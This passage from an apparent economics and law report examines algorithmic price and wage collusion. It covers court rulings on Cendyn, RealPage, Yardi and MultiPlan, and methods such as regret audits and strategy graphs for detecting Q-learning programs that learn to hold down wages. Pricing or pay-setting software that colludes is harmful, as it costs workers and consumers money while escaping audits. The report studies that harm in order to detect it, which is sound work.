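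Plaintiffs seldom have a recording or an email that proves rivals made an agreement, so courts also accept circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs begin with parallel conduct, meaning that the rivals did similar things at similar times. Because rivals often face the same conditions and make the same choice independently, plaintiffs must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behavior that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy, like exchanged assurances.

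Motive and odd behavior are weak evidence of an agreement when there are only a few firms. In the circle model, an employer that pays 5.2 gives up an extra 259.2 in the next period by not raising its wage. The threat of a wage war explains this sacrifice just as well as an agreement does. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided Cornish-Adebiyi, acknowledges that in markets with a few dominant firms, motive and odd behavior may only show that the firms watch each other. Plaintiffs in such markets need evidence of contact or of shared information.

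### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Both hotel cases concern Cendyn's room-pricing software, which recommends rates at least once a day. In both, the hotels and Cendyn asked the court to dismiss the complaint. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly describe a violation. Except for the rulings, the table therefore lists guests' allegations rather than court findings.

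| | Las Vegas (Gibson) | Atlantic City (Cornish-Adebiyi) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Guests dropped this claim on appeal | Main claim |
| Software uses rivals' confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Share of recommendations accepted | 90 percent, from Cendyn's advertising | 90 percent |
| Overriding a recommendation | Requires permission | Requires permission, and Cendyn scores hotels on how often they do it |
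| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Ruling on appeal | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |

The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, so they could argue only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. Judge Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, compared Cendyn to a tax adviser. He reasoned that a hotel that pays for advice is still free to set its own rates, so the contract doesn't restrain competition for guests.

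The guests also complained that the software had led hotels to charge more for fewer rooms instead of trying to fill them. Bea answered that firms are supposed to maximize profit. By the same reasoning, an employer would not violate Section 1 by using software to exploit its own monopsony power more fully.

The ruling leaves two questions open. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a vendor. That question would arise if an employer let a vendor's program set pay and no manager could change it. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025) reported, and the Supreme Court refused to take it in April 2026.

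In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests allege that each hotel sent Cendyn its current room prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. They also allege that a Cendyn executive urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

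The guests say that between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022, the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) describes both increases as higher room rates, but in the court's opinion the 22 percent is revenue. The opinion cites increases in average daily rates of about $15 to $60 by 2019, depending on the hotel.

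Higher prices with lower occupancy are the same sign of coordination that Calder-Wang and Kim looked for in rents. But the figures are rough. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, so if the combined revenue includes it, part of the increase comes from adding a hotel. US consumer prices also rose by about 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the 25 percent.

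The court found the hotels' behavior suspicious because casinos make most of their money from gambling, so a casino with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates and bring in gamblers. The court reasoned that a casino would hold back from cutting rates only if it knew its competitors would not undercut it. The judges wrote that this supports an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

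One explanation economists can offer is tacit collusion, in which each hotel may leave its rates alone because it expects the others to match any cut. Offering cheap rooms may also have become less worthwhile. In the state reports the court cites, the share of revenue from gambling fell from about 72 to 55 percent between 2017 and 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent.

The alleged data sharing is better evidence, because hotels can watch each other's public rates without giving confidential figures to a vendor that also advises their competitors. But a hotel might also share its data innocently, to get better forecasts. The 90 percent acceptance rate is ambiguous too, since managers could be accepting the recommendations because they are good advice.

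The hotels argued that they could always override the software. The Third Circuit replied that prices are fixed once competitors agree on them, even if the competitors don't always follow the agreement. The Ninth Circuit takes the same view. Judge Bea cites a 1960 case in which car dealers had agreed to use a price list as a starting point. The agreement was illegal even though no dealer had to follow the list. Hospitals that agreed to start from a vendor's pay range could likewise be fixing wages, even if their managers often paid something else.

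Mayer Brown considers the two hotel rulings compatible, because only the Atlantic City guests alleged that the software pooled confidential data. Kully and Kadoura see an emerging consensus among courts around the same point. Still, both groups of guests were describing products from the same vendor, Cendyn, which may turn out not to have pooled the data at all. The Third Circuit ruled that guests don't have to explain how proprietary software works before they've had a chance to examine it. Baker McKenzie emphasizes that the court did not decide how the software works or whether anyone broke the law. The case has gone back to the trial court, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026).

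### After the complaint: Yardi and RealPage

If a case survives a motion to dismiss, the parties must hand over evidence, which is called discovery. A judge can then grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing important to dispute. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, reports that Mach v. Yardi Systems was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach the summary judgment stage.

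Tenants in California accused landlords of sharing private rent information through Yardi's software. In discovery, Yardi produced evidence showing that the software used each landlord's figures only for that landlord's purposes, not to recommend rents to competitors. In October 2025, the court ruled for Yardi and the landlords. It saw no basis for inferring an agreement without shared information, and it held that using the same software was not enough.

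The ruling is a reason for caution about the Atlantic City allegations, which rest on a similar claim about what happens inside a vendor's system. But it doesn't clear other vendors, whose software may treat data differently, and it applied California law as it stood before an amendment took effect in 2026.

The RealPage case ended in a settlement, so it produced no such findings. The US Justice Department had accused the company of gathering confidential data from competing landlords and using it to recommend rents. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, the settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to determine rents and would restrict its use of lease data less than 12 months old to train its model. RealPage would also have to change features that encouraged landlords to accept its recommendations or that favored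 raising rents over lowering them. Under the resulting consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, RealPage must also limit how detailed its recommendations are and accept a court-appointed monitor, according to Mayer Brown.

Several landlords settled too. LivCor agreed not to use software that bases its rents on competitors' private data, and not to let its own data be used in recommendations to others. Cortland and Greystar, the largest US landlord, accepted similar terms.

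Similar terms for a pay tool would let the vendor use an employer's own payroll and public job advertisements, but not competitors' payrolls. The terms would stop the tool from reacting to a rival's unadvertised raise. They would not stop several employers from receiving the same mistaken advice, since a model that uses no current private data can still underestimate how readily workers leave. They also would not affect separate programs, each learning only from posted wages and its own firm's profits.

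Vendors that supply data without recommending a price have done better in court. In December 2025, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a case against Datacomp, which allegedly gave mobile home companies detailed information about one another's current and future lot rents. The data identified the companies, but Datacomp did not recommend what to charge, and the court held that giving it confidential data was not enough to show an agreement. Earlier that year, the same court dismissed a suit over Demand360, a program from the travel technology company Amadeus, because it found the link between shared hotel occupancy data and a conspiracy too weak.

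By this reasoning, workers would find it harder to prove a wage-fixing conspiracy among employers that buy a salary benchmark than among employers that follow a tool's recommended wage. The economic difference may be small, because if an employer always pays the benchmark's median, the benchmark works much like a recommendation.

### Buyers accused of underpaying

Most of these suits accuse sellers of charging too much. Mayer Brown warns that the same legal reasoning could apply to hiring and pay software, where employers would be accused of paying workers too little. Courts are already considering claims that buyers in healthcare pay too little.

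The largest case concerns MultiPlan, a company that helps US health insurers decide what to pay out-of-network doctors, who have no contract with the patient's insurer. Doctors and other providers accuse MultiPlan and more than 700 insurers of conspiring to underpay them by letting one of MultiPlan's algorithms decide the payments. Hogan Lovells' *Legal scrutiny rising for algorithmic pricing in health care* reports that in June 2025 a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim of ordinary price fixing among the insurers but allowed a hub-and-spoke claim to proceed. Like the Atlantic City ruling, this decision concerns only whether the allegations are plausible.

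The court held that insurers could be acting in parallel even if they used the algorithm in different ways. An agreement to keep payments within a range below the market rate would be enough, even though an insurer could reject MultiPlan's figure. This could matter for pay tools, which often recommend a range. Two hospitals might offer nurses $36 and $38 an hour and still be following the same low range.

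The court also thought that using MultiPlan would be against an insurer's interest unless other insurers used it too. If only one insurer paid doctors too little, it could lose subscribers, presumably because doctors would bill patients for the difference. Competition for subscribers, rather than for doctors, should have kept the payments up.

An employer that alone follows advice to pay too little loses workers. In the running example, where each of many employers has 100 workers at the competitive wage of $20, an employer that alone paid $15 would keep only 50 of them, and its profit would fall from $1,000 an hour to $750. If every employer paid $15, each would earn $1,125. A manager who understood this would accept a recommendation of $15 only if confident that rivals were doing the same. A manager who trusted the software might also accept it, at least until the workers left, so lawyers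 would need to find out what the manager knew.

The number of firms also affects what plaintiffs can infer. Mayer Brown counts five casino-hotels among the defendants in Atlantic City, few enough to watch one another's prices without help. More than 700 insurers could hardly do that, so if their payments are coordinated, a common intermediary is a much more likely explanation than tacit collusion. But low payments alone don't show coordination, because an out-of-network doctor may have little bargaining power against any insurer.

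Hogan Lovells describes two other suits of this kind. One accuses Zelis, another healthcare data company, of a scheme similar to MultiPlan's. In the other, independent pharmacies say that GoodRx conspired with four pharmacy benefit managers, which handle drug coverage for insurers, to reduce what pharmacies receive for generic drugs.

The doctors' cases resemble wage setting because the alleged conspirators are buyers. But a nurse can leave a hospital that pays badly for one that pays better, while a doctor treats whoever comes in, and the patient has already chosen the insurer. A win for the doctors would show that buyers who use a common algorithm can be liable in the same way as sellers, but it would provide little evidence of how far similar software could push down wages.

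### Wage data in the meat industry

The meat industry cases are directly about wages, though not wages set by learning software. In United States v. Cargill Meat Solutions, the Justice Department accused poultry processors of exchanging information about plant workers' pay through a consultancy. Workers brought their own class actions, including Jien v. Perdue Farms over pay at poultry plants and Brown v. JBS over pay at beef and pork plants.

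One processor, Wayne-Sanderson, has reached settlements worth nearly $70 million with poultry workers, according to Law360's *Wayne-Sanderson Says Wage Claims Blocked By $70M Deal*. In 2026, the company asked a federal court in Maryland to enforce the settlements and block wage-suppression claims by dozens of people who were suing or threatening to sue in Alabama.

A settlement doesn't measure how much wages fell, because the amount a company will pay to end a case depends on its legal costs and its fear of losing as well as on what it did. The best available estimate of the wage loss may be from Gottfries and Jarosch, whose model of a similar industry put it at 2 to 3 percent.

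Employers can be held liable for exchanging pay data, even without proof that they agreed on a wage, if plaintiffs show under the rule of reason that the exchange harmed competition. The Third Circuit notes that exchanging information isn't illegal per se but can help competitors coordinate, and cites Todd v. Exxon, a 2001 case in which an employee accused oil companies of sharing detailed salary data. Plaintiffs could therefore bring two separate claims over a pay tool that pools payroll data, one that its clients agreed to follow it and one that the pooling itself lowered wages.

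Agri Stats, a company that collects and distributes data on the poultry industry, faces similar accusations about chicken prices. In a 2016 suit, consumers allege that producers coordinated to limit supply. In August 2026 they asked the court for final approval of a settlement with Agri Stats, according to *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026). The company would remove competitor-specific prices from its reports, drop some rankings of participants, and stop distributing some sales reports and market forecasts. Other defendants have settled for more than $200 million in total, and the case continues against the rest.

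These changes target information that shows a company how a particular rival is behaving. A settlement that only changed what clients see would not be enough for a tool that recommends pay, because the tool could still respond to a rival's raise without showing anyone the figures.

### Why workers struggle to sue as a group

Few people would hire lawyers and economists to recover a few percent of their own pay, so most wage-fixing claims are practical only as class actions, in which a few workers sue on behalf of everyone affected. A judge must first certify the class. For certification in a damages claim, workers have to show that the questions they have in common matter more than their individual circumstances.

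In Outpatient Medical Center Employee Antitrust Litigation, healthcare workers accused three employers of agreeing not to recruit one another's senior staff. Inside Class Actions reports that in 2026 the federal court in Illinois excluded their expert's statistical analysis of pay, then found the remaining evidence too weak to show that the alleged agreement had harmed the whole class.

The workers argued that the agreement hurt people a rival would otherwise have recruited, because they lost either a better job or an offer they could have used to get a raise. But these people did different jobs in different places, and many could have worked for other employers, some outside healthcare. The court would therefore have had to examine each person's qualifications and options.

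To argue that everyone else's pay was also held down, the workers relied on the pay-equity norm that Masur and Posner describe. If an employer keeps pay in line across similar jobs, holding down one person's salary also holds down their colleagues'. The court found that pay at these employers was not rigid enough to support this argument, because it depended on performance and other individual factors.

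The case involved neither software nor a shared wage, so it doesn't rule out a class action over a pay tool. Workers might do better if many employers used the same formula for the same job, because they could then show how it affected everyone. Nurses at different hospitals, for example, could all point to the same recommended range. The vendor's records might also show what the tool would have recommended without the competitors' data.

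Tools that calculate a different wage for each person would make a class action harder. A program might offer one driver less because that driver has accepted low offers before, and another less because demand is weak. Workers would have to separate the effect of any coordination from that of these individual adjustments, possibly person by person. That could give a court reasons to treat each worker's claim separately, even if the software harmed a large group.

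### A case against learning agents

The plaintiffs in these cases blame a shared vendor or some other contact between firms. They do not claim that separate programs learned to collude, so the suits provide no evidence that this has happened outside a simulation, for prices or for wages.

In the Atlantic City opinion, the judges write in general terms that AI could let competitors coordinate without communicating, and that adaptive software might begin to help firms collude long after they adopt it. They use the second point to explain why it might not matter that the hotels bought the software over a 14-year period. Such a delay would fit the evidence from German gas stations. But the judges were drawing on research and outside briefs, not on evidence about how Cendyn's product had learned.

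They also borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under this test, if a guy named Bob couldn't lawfully collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The test works well for a vendor, whose role a person could fill, but nobody occupies Bob's position in the wage simulation by Dawid and colleagues. The two programs in that simulation act like a pair of managers who separately adjust pay in response to their own results and, on one platform, to the other's posted wage, which is conduct that Section 1 allows.

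Suppose two hospitals separately install learning programs, and nurses' pay gradually falls from the competitive wage of $20 to the collusive $15. The nurses could show parallel conduct and a motive. They could also show that each hospital was passing up a chance to hire more staff, but the other program's likely response might explain that. If the hospitals had exchanged no private data and made no promises, the nurses would probably lose under either hotel ruling. Showing that each hospital knew the other had bought the same program would not be enough, since Bea specifically rejects that argument.

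The result could change if the hospitals had agreed on how to set up the programs. In the simulation, wages fell close to the collusive level only when both programs ran without experience replay. If the hospitals agreed to switch replay off for that reason, they would probably be fixing wages, just as if they had agreed on $15, and an email about a technical setting could become the main evidence. If one hospital switched it off because a test had shown higher profits, and the other later did the same for its own reasons, the nurses would earn just as little but would have no agreement to prove.

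## Methods for detecting algorithmic wage collusion

Economists trying to detect tacit collusion look for wages that competition can't explain, whereas courts look for an agreement. Finding such wages is difficult because a wide range of wages is consistent with competition.

Suppose the two employers on the circle both pay 14.4 and hire 52 workers each. These payroll records are consistent with either competition or partial collusion, depending on the strength of workers' tastes, *e*. If *e* is 0.3, 14.4 is the competitive wage, and each employer is using only its own power over wages. If *e* is 0.2, the competitive wage is 19.6 and the collusive wage is 5.2, so 14.4 is 36 percent of the way to collusion.

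The cases differ in what an employer would gain by paying more. Raising the wage by 1 costs the employer 52 in extra pay for existing staff. If *e* is 0.3, the raise attracts about 3.3 workers, who bring in roughly 52, so the employer gains nothing. If *e* is 0.2, the raise attracts five workers, who bring in roughly 78, so the employer gains about 26. An employer that passes up this gain either fears its rival's response or hasn't noticed the opportunity.

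Low pay alone therefore does not prove collusion, and an investigator has to know both how readily workers move and how much they add to revenue. If each worker adds 24.8 instead of 30, then 14.4 is the competitive wage even when *e* is 0.2.

The table lists five ways to find the missing information or do without it. Each can wrongly flag employers who are competing (a false positive) or miss employers whose wages are below the competitive level (a false negative). Incomplete learning is a likely source of false negatives because it can lower wages without any punishment for an investigator to find.

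| Method | Data needed | Tried on wages? | Can it catch incomplete learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a wage change | Copies of the programs | Not with programs | Only with an extra calculation |
| Audit decisions for regret | Detailed logs from each program | No | Yes |
| Compare wages before and after adoption | Wages and adoption dates at rival employers | Only at a single company | Yes |
| Estimate what workers add | Output, costs, wages and employment | Yes, on a human cartel | Yes |
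| Screen wage patterns | Wages | Not as a test of algorithms | Unreliably |

### Forcing one employer to raise pay

Calvano and colleagues tested their pricing programs by forcing one to cut its price. To adapt the test to wages, an investigator would freeze copies of two employers' programs, make one raise its wage for a single period and watch how the other responds. A labor shortage can't explain a response, because the investigator caused the raise. Employer power alone shouldn't produce one either, since employers with separate pools of workers have no reason to react to each other.

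But employers who compete for the same workers also respond to raises. Suppose both pay 5.2 and the investigator forces one up to 12.4. If the other expects that wage to last and cares only about its next profit, it will pay 16, which earns it the most, 980. If it pays 19.6, it earns only 915.2. The 64.8 in profit it gives up is better evidence of punishment than the raise itself.

The closest thing to a test on real wages is the research on how hospitals responded when nearby veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay. It measured whether pay changed, but not whether the hospitals sacrificed profit.

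Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, show that a program's response to a forced price change can easily be mistaken for punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's pricing market and then froze their strategies. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both later returned to their old pattern. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the level that maximizes joint profit, the other still cut its price in 960 pairs, even though a cartel would have little reason to punish such an increase.

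Each frozen program reacts only to the last pair of prices. In 89 percent of cases, the programs' combined responses eventually led from every one of the 225 possible pairs back to the same price or cycle of prices. Prices in those cases would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause, so a price drop followed by a recovery is weak evidence of punishment. The result doesn't rule punishment out, because theory allows for strategies that punish every departure from the usual price, even upward ones.

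Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether undercutting was profitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, similar to what Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best long-run plan against a rival whose strategy was held fixed raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano's stricter stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 percent. The programs' responses thus discouraged a brief price cut but not a better-planned one.

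This seems to conflict with Calvano's finding that imperfect play cost the programs only 0.2 percent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only single price changes, not longer plans.

An investigator should therefore force wage cuts as well as raises, and calculate the most profitable plan against the frozen rival. The calculation can also reveal incomplete learning. On the bidding platform simulated by Dawid and colleagues, a frozen program can't respond to its rival's raise, so an investigator who looked only for punishment would clear both employers. The calculation would show that one of them could increase its profit by 20 percent by paying more.

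Such false negatives could be common, since most of the price cuts Frick forced in simulations did not lose money. Freezing the programs can also hide a response, because a program that is still learning may react to its falling profit. Investigators would need to run the test with learning switched on as well.

### Mapping a program's responses

An investigator with access to frozen programs can also check what each would do in every possible situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, represent these responses as a graph. Each point is a pair of prices from the last period, with an arrow to the pair the programs would choose next.

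When pricing programs compete, many of the points representing their prices lead directly to the competitive price. If the programs punish deviations instead, a deviation leads to low prices before high ones return, so many paths run through the same point. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the size of this bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the collusion index. The auditor doesn't need to know costs, demand, or which prices the points represent.

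This avoids the identification problem, but a bottleneck shows only the route by which prices recover. The results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this route may not make undercutting unprofitable. Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat the map as a reason to investigate further rather than as a finding of collusion. They offer no cutoff that applies across markets, and a bottleneck may come from situations that were rare in the program's training.

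The map can also miss collusion. In a small version of the market with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained a high price sustained by the threat of permanent competition. The map can miss incomplete learning too, because two wage-setting programs that return to a wage of 5.2 whatever happened before produce a map with the same shape as that of competing programs.

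Nobody seems to have tried the method on wages, and the maps could become very large. With 28 possible wages and a memory of one period, there are 784 situations to check for two employers and more than 600,000 for four.

### Auditing past decisions for regret

An auditor can check whether a program's past decisions made business sense, without testing the program itself. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose doing this by measuring regret, the extra profit a firm would have earned if it had made better choices while its rivals' choices stayed the same.

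In the opening example, both employers pay 14.4 and earn 811.2 per period. If *e* is 0.2, either could have earned 845 by paying 17, so each one's regret is 33.8 per period. If *e* is 0.3, neither could have earned more by paying a different wage, so each one's regret is zero. The audit can distinguish these cases because the program occasionally tries other wages, and its log records how many workers each wage attracted.

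For each period, the log must contain the wage the program paid, the number of workers it attracted, and the program's probability of choosing each possible wage. The auditor needs these probabilities to give enough weight to wages the program rarely tried. He or she does not need to see the rival's wages.

Bichler and colleagues give the usual definition of regret, which compares a firm's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter definition, which checks separately for each price the firm charged whether replacing it with another would have earned more. In their example, a seller recognizes customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30, but matches its rival's collusive price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned more, so the seller has zero regret under the usual definition. It has positive regret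 under the stricter one, because it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

In principle, the audit distinguishes collusion from employer power and from common shocks. An employer that acts alone and already pays its most profitable wage has no regret, however low that wage is. An employer that raises pay whenever nurses are scarce also has no regret, even if every other hospital does the same.

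The audit can also catch incomplete learning. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, applied it to Q-learning sellers that had no memory of past prices and so could not follow a punishment strategy. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the researchers' example threshold for passing.

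However, the same seller would have passed if the auditor had thought its cost might be as high as 0.3, because its estimated regret at that cost was 0.003. For wages, the corresponding unknown is how much a worker adds. If both employers on the circle pay the collusive wage of 5.2, each has a regret of 259.2. But if the auditor accepts that a worker might add only 15.6 instead of 30, the competitive wage at that lower value is 5.2 and the regret is zero.

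Passing the test therefore rules out only collusion that no believable cost could explain, so Hartline and colleagues call the result "plausible non-collusion". A pass would be weak assurance for a hospital, where it is hard to say how much revenue one more nurse brings in. A firm can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to compete harder.

Auditors would have to check every employer in a market, because one employer passing the audit would not rule out collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes a case in which prices rise even though one seller has no regret in the strict sense. Hartline and colleagues (2025) point out that the other seller would fail the audit.

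Firms can fail the audit without colluding, for instance because their software is bad at finding profitable prices. The researchers think this is acceptable, since better software is readily available. But an employer may also fail because it forgoes profit out of generosity. If it pays 24.6 while its rival pays 19.6, it gives up 125 in profit per period, and it would make no sense to accuse it of suppressing wages. An audit of wages should count only the profit an employer could have gained by paying more.

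The slow employer in the earlier example of fast pricing rules is another doubtful case. It pays 14.4 because it knows its rival's software will react, and its regret is 76 per period, although neither employer is punishing the other. Hartline and colleagues would count this as collusion because their definition of non-collusion requires a firm to respond as profitably as it can to its rivals' current prices. Others might call it ordinary strategic behavior.

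The amount of data may be the greatest obstacle. For a seller that chooses among five prices and tries each at least 2 percent of the time, the formula in the 2024 paper requires about 360 million periods to reach 95 percent confidence with a margin of error of 5 percent of the highest price. At one price a minute, that would take more than 680 years. The formula is a cautious guarantee, and less data may often be enough. But the simulated audit in the 2025 paper covered a million periods, which would take almost two years at that pace.

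The 2025 version removes the requirement to try every price. For untried prices, it assumes the highest regret that the data allow. An employer that never tested higher wages might then fail simply because it couldn't show that they would have been unprofitable.

Workers' slowness to change jobs creates the opposite error. As the first section noted, the elasticity of labor supply is much lower in the short run than in the long run. With an elasticity of 1.5, the competitive wage is 60 percent of what a worker adds, while with an elasticity of 5 it is 83 percent. An auditor who counts only the workers who move immediately could clear an employer that pays far too little. Regret audits seem best suited to online platforms, where workers choose tasks quickly and employers can change their offers often. Nobody appears to have tried one on wages.

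### Comparing wages before and after rivals adopt a tool

Investigators who can't examine the software can check whether wages fell after competing employers began to use it. They need those employers' wages and adoption dates, along with wages in similar places where no employer adopted the software. If a shortage of nurses raises pay by 4 percent everywhere, comparing the two groups removes that increase from the estimated effect of the software.

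Collusion would probably be harder to distinguish from employer power than it was from seller power in German gasoline, where margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. Pay software may lower wages even when only one employer adopts it, for instance by tailoring offers to each worker, and rivals then react. On the circle, if the software leads one employer to pay 1 less, the other can pay 0.5 less because it faces weaker competition. If both adopt it, each pays 1.5 less even without colluding.

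A larger fall in wages where both employers adopt algorithms therefore shows collusion only if it exceeds what these ordinary reactions would produce. Estimating those reactions again requires knowing how readily workers move.

The comparison measures wages and not their causes, so it would detect incomplete learning but can't distinguish it from punishment or from a vendor's statistical mistake.

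Small effects on wages are hard to detect without data from many towns. Suppose a tool slows wage growth by 1 percentage point a year, and wage growth varies between towns with a standard deviation of 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect in one year at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 63 towns where the main employers had adopted the tool and 63 where they had not. More years of data would help, but other things that affect wages would also change over that time.

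If researchers infer adoption dates from sudden changes in pay, as the gasoline study did with prices, they could mistake a minimum wage increase for joint adoption, because it can make many employers change their pay in the same month. They could also miss the effect of software that learns gradually, because wages might start to fall only long after adoption. Researchers seem to have tried the comparison on wages only at Uber.

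### Inferring collusion from production data

Researchers can try to estimate one of the two missing numbers, the revenue a worker adds, from a firm's output. Suppose a mine pays $17.50 an hour and wages make up 35 percent of its revenue. If researchers estimate from many mines' records that 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.6 percent, an additional hour of work adds 0.6 / 0.35, or about 1.71, times its wage. That is $30, provided the mine can sell more coal without lowering its price.

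The next step is to estimate how much of the $12.50 gap each employer could create on its own. With an elasticity of 2, as in the running example, the competitive wage is $20. The mine pays $2.50 less than that, which suggests collusion. If the true elasticity is 1.4, however, the competitive wage is $17.50, which is what the mine pays, so the gap doesn't suggest collusion. An error in the output estimate matters just as much. If 1 percent more labor raises output by only 0.5 percent, a worker adds $25 and the competitive wage is $16.67, so the mine pays more than it would under competition.

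Delabastita and Rubens used production and cost data to study 227 Belgian coal firms. Their method detected collusion through the 1897 cartel without being given the cartel's start date. They found that the cartel explained the fast growth of markdowns after 1900. An earlier summary from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics describes collusion as stable from 1845 to 1900 and then rising sharply. The law at the time tolerated collusion among employers but forbade it among workers.

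The method found a known cartel without being given its date, which is good evidence that it can work on wages. But a test on one industry can't establish how often it would wrongly flag employers who aren't colluding. The Belgian records also cover almost 70 years, and few investigators of new software will have records that long. The length helps because an error that stays the same from year to year distorts the level of the markdown more than its changes.

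According to Radboud University, the researchers believe their method also suits modern labor markets. It would probably work best where output is easy to measure, such as in a warehouse that can count parcels. A hospital would struggle to measure what one more nurse adds to patients' care.

Common shocks can mislead investigators when pay adjusts slowly. If higher coal prices raise a worker's value from $30 to $33, the competitive wage rises from $20 to $22. An employer that reviews pay once a year may keep paying $20 for months, and the $2 gap will look like collusion.

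The method doesn't depend on how wages became low, so it could detect low wages caused by incomplete learning, but it could not show that software was responsible. Sharma's test on Indian garment makers, which tracks employment at competing firms when one firm's orders surge, has the same limitation. It avoids estimating what each worker adds, but it requires a surge large enough to end the collusion.

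### Screening wage patterns

A screen is a test that investigators can easily run on many markets to decide which to examine more closely. One candidate is low wage variance, because employers who have settled on a common wage may avoid changing it for fear of starting a wage war. No study seems to have tested low variance as a sign of algorithmic wage collusion.

Wages can be stable or similar for many innocent reasons, including annual pay reviews, minimum wages, round numbers and salary benchmarks. A screen that flags stable or similar wages would therefore produce many false positives, including among employers that have monopsony power but don't collude.

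Screening for low wage variation could point investigators toward the wrong programs. In simulations by Dawid and colleagues, programs trained without experience replay colluded, and their wages varied more from run to run than those of programs trained with it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 40 percent of the Q-learning pairs they trained settled into a cycle of prices instead of a constant price.

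The vendor example in the section on shared software supports the same conclusion. Wages in that example varied more when employers agreed to adopt a vendor's software together ($12 to $18) than when each designed its own ($18 to $22).

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a more specific test for two sellers that use Q-learning. The test uses only prices to assess whether the sellers chose their learning settings competitively or in a way that helps them collude. It checks how noisy the prices are and whether the two sellers' prices follow the same distribution. If the prices are noisy and similarly distributed, it checks whether their average is near the bottom of the price range.

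In a simulation, the researchers know where the competitive price lies in that range. An investigator studying wages would have to know whether 14.4 is close to the competitive wage, which the opening example did not establish. The test also assumes that both firms use Q-learning.

If collusion is rare, even an accurate screen would flag mostly competitive markets. Suppose 20 of 1,000 local labor markets are collusive, and a screen catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged markets would be collusive.

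If investigators then applied a second test with the same error rates to the flagged markets, about 13 collusive markets and two or three competitive ones would remain flagged. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests rely on the same wrong estimate of how readily workers change jobs, they will tend to misclassify the same markets.

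## Oversight of pay-setting algorithms in use

An employer can review its pay software carefully and still miss tacit collusion. Suppose two hospitals in a town each install a program that learns to set nurses' pay and have their compliance staff check it. Both programs pass because they set pay above the legal minimum, treat men and women alike, use only data the hospital may lawfully hold, and keep labor costs down as instructed. If nurses still earn $15 an hour instead of the competitive $20, neither review would reveal it, because neither team knows how the other hospital's program would respond to a raise.

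The harm comes from the combination of programs. Calvano's trained pricing programs, for instance, colluded far less at first when paired with programs they had not trained with, though the programs themselves had not changed.

The hospitals can't easily investigate together either. They would have to compare wages, hiring plans and perhaps software settings, and competitors who exchange such information may be breaking antitrust law. A vendor that serves both could investigate, but it may profit from any wage coordination it finds. That leaves a public authority, or someone it appoints, to examine the market as well as each program.

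### Federal guidelines and enforcement

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law. Their *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) explains how they apply it to employers. Competitors who agree on a pay range, ceiling or starting point may be fixing wages even if they never settle on a specific figure. Employers who exchange pay data through a third party's algorithm may also break the law, even if they don't have to follow its recommendations strictly. The same rules cover pay for independent contractors.

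The idea predates pay-setting software. One of the agencies' examples is a 1994 settlement with a society of personnel managers in Utah. The government accused the managers of sharing nurses' current and future wages so that hospitals could keep pay low.

The guidelines have no legal force, and FTC commissioners approved them by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against them, objected to their release in the last days of the Biden administration, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Neither agency appears to have withdrawn them since.

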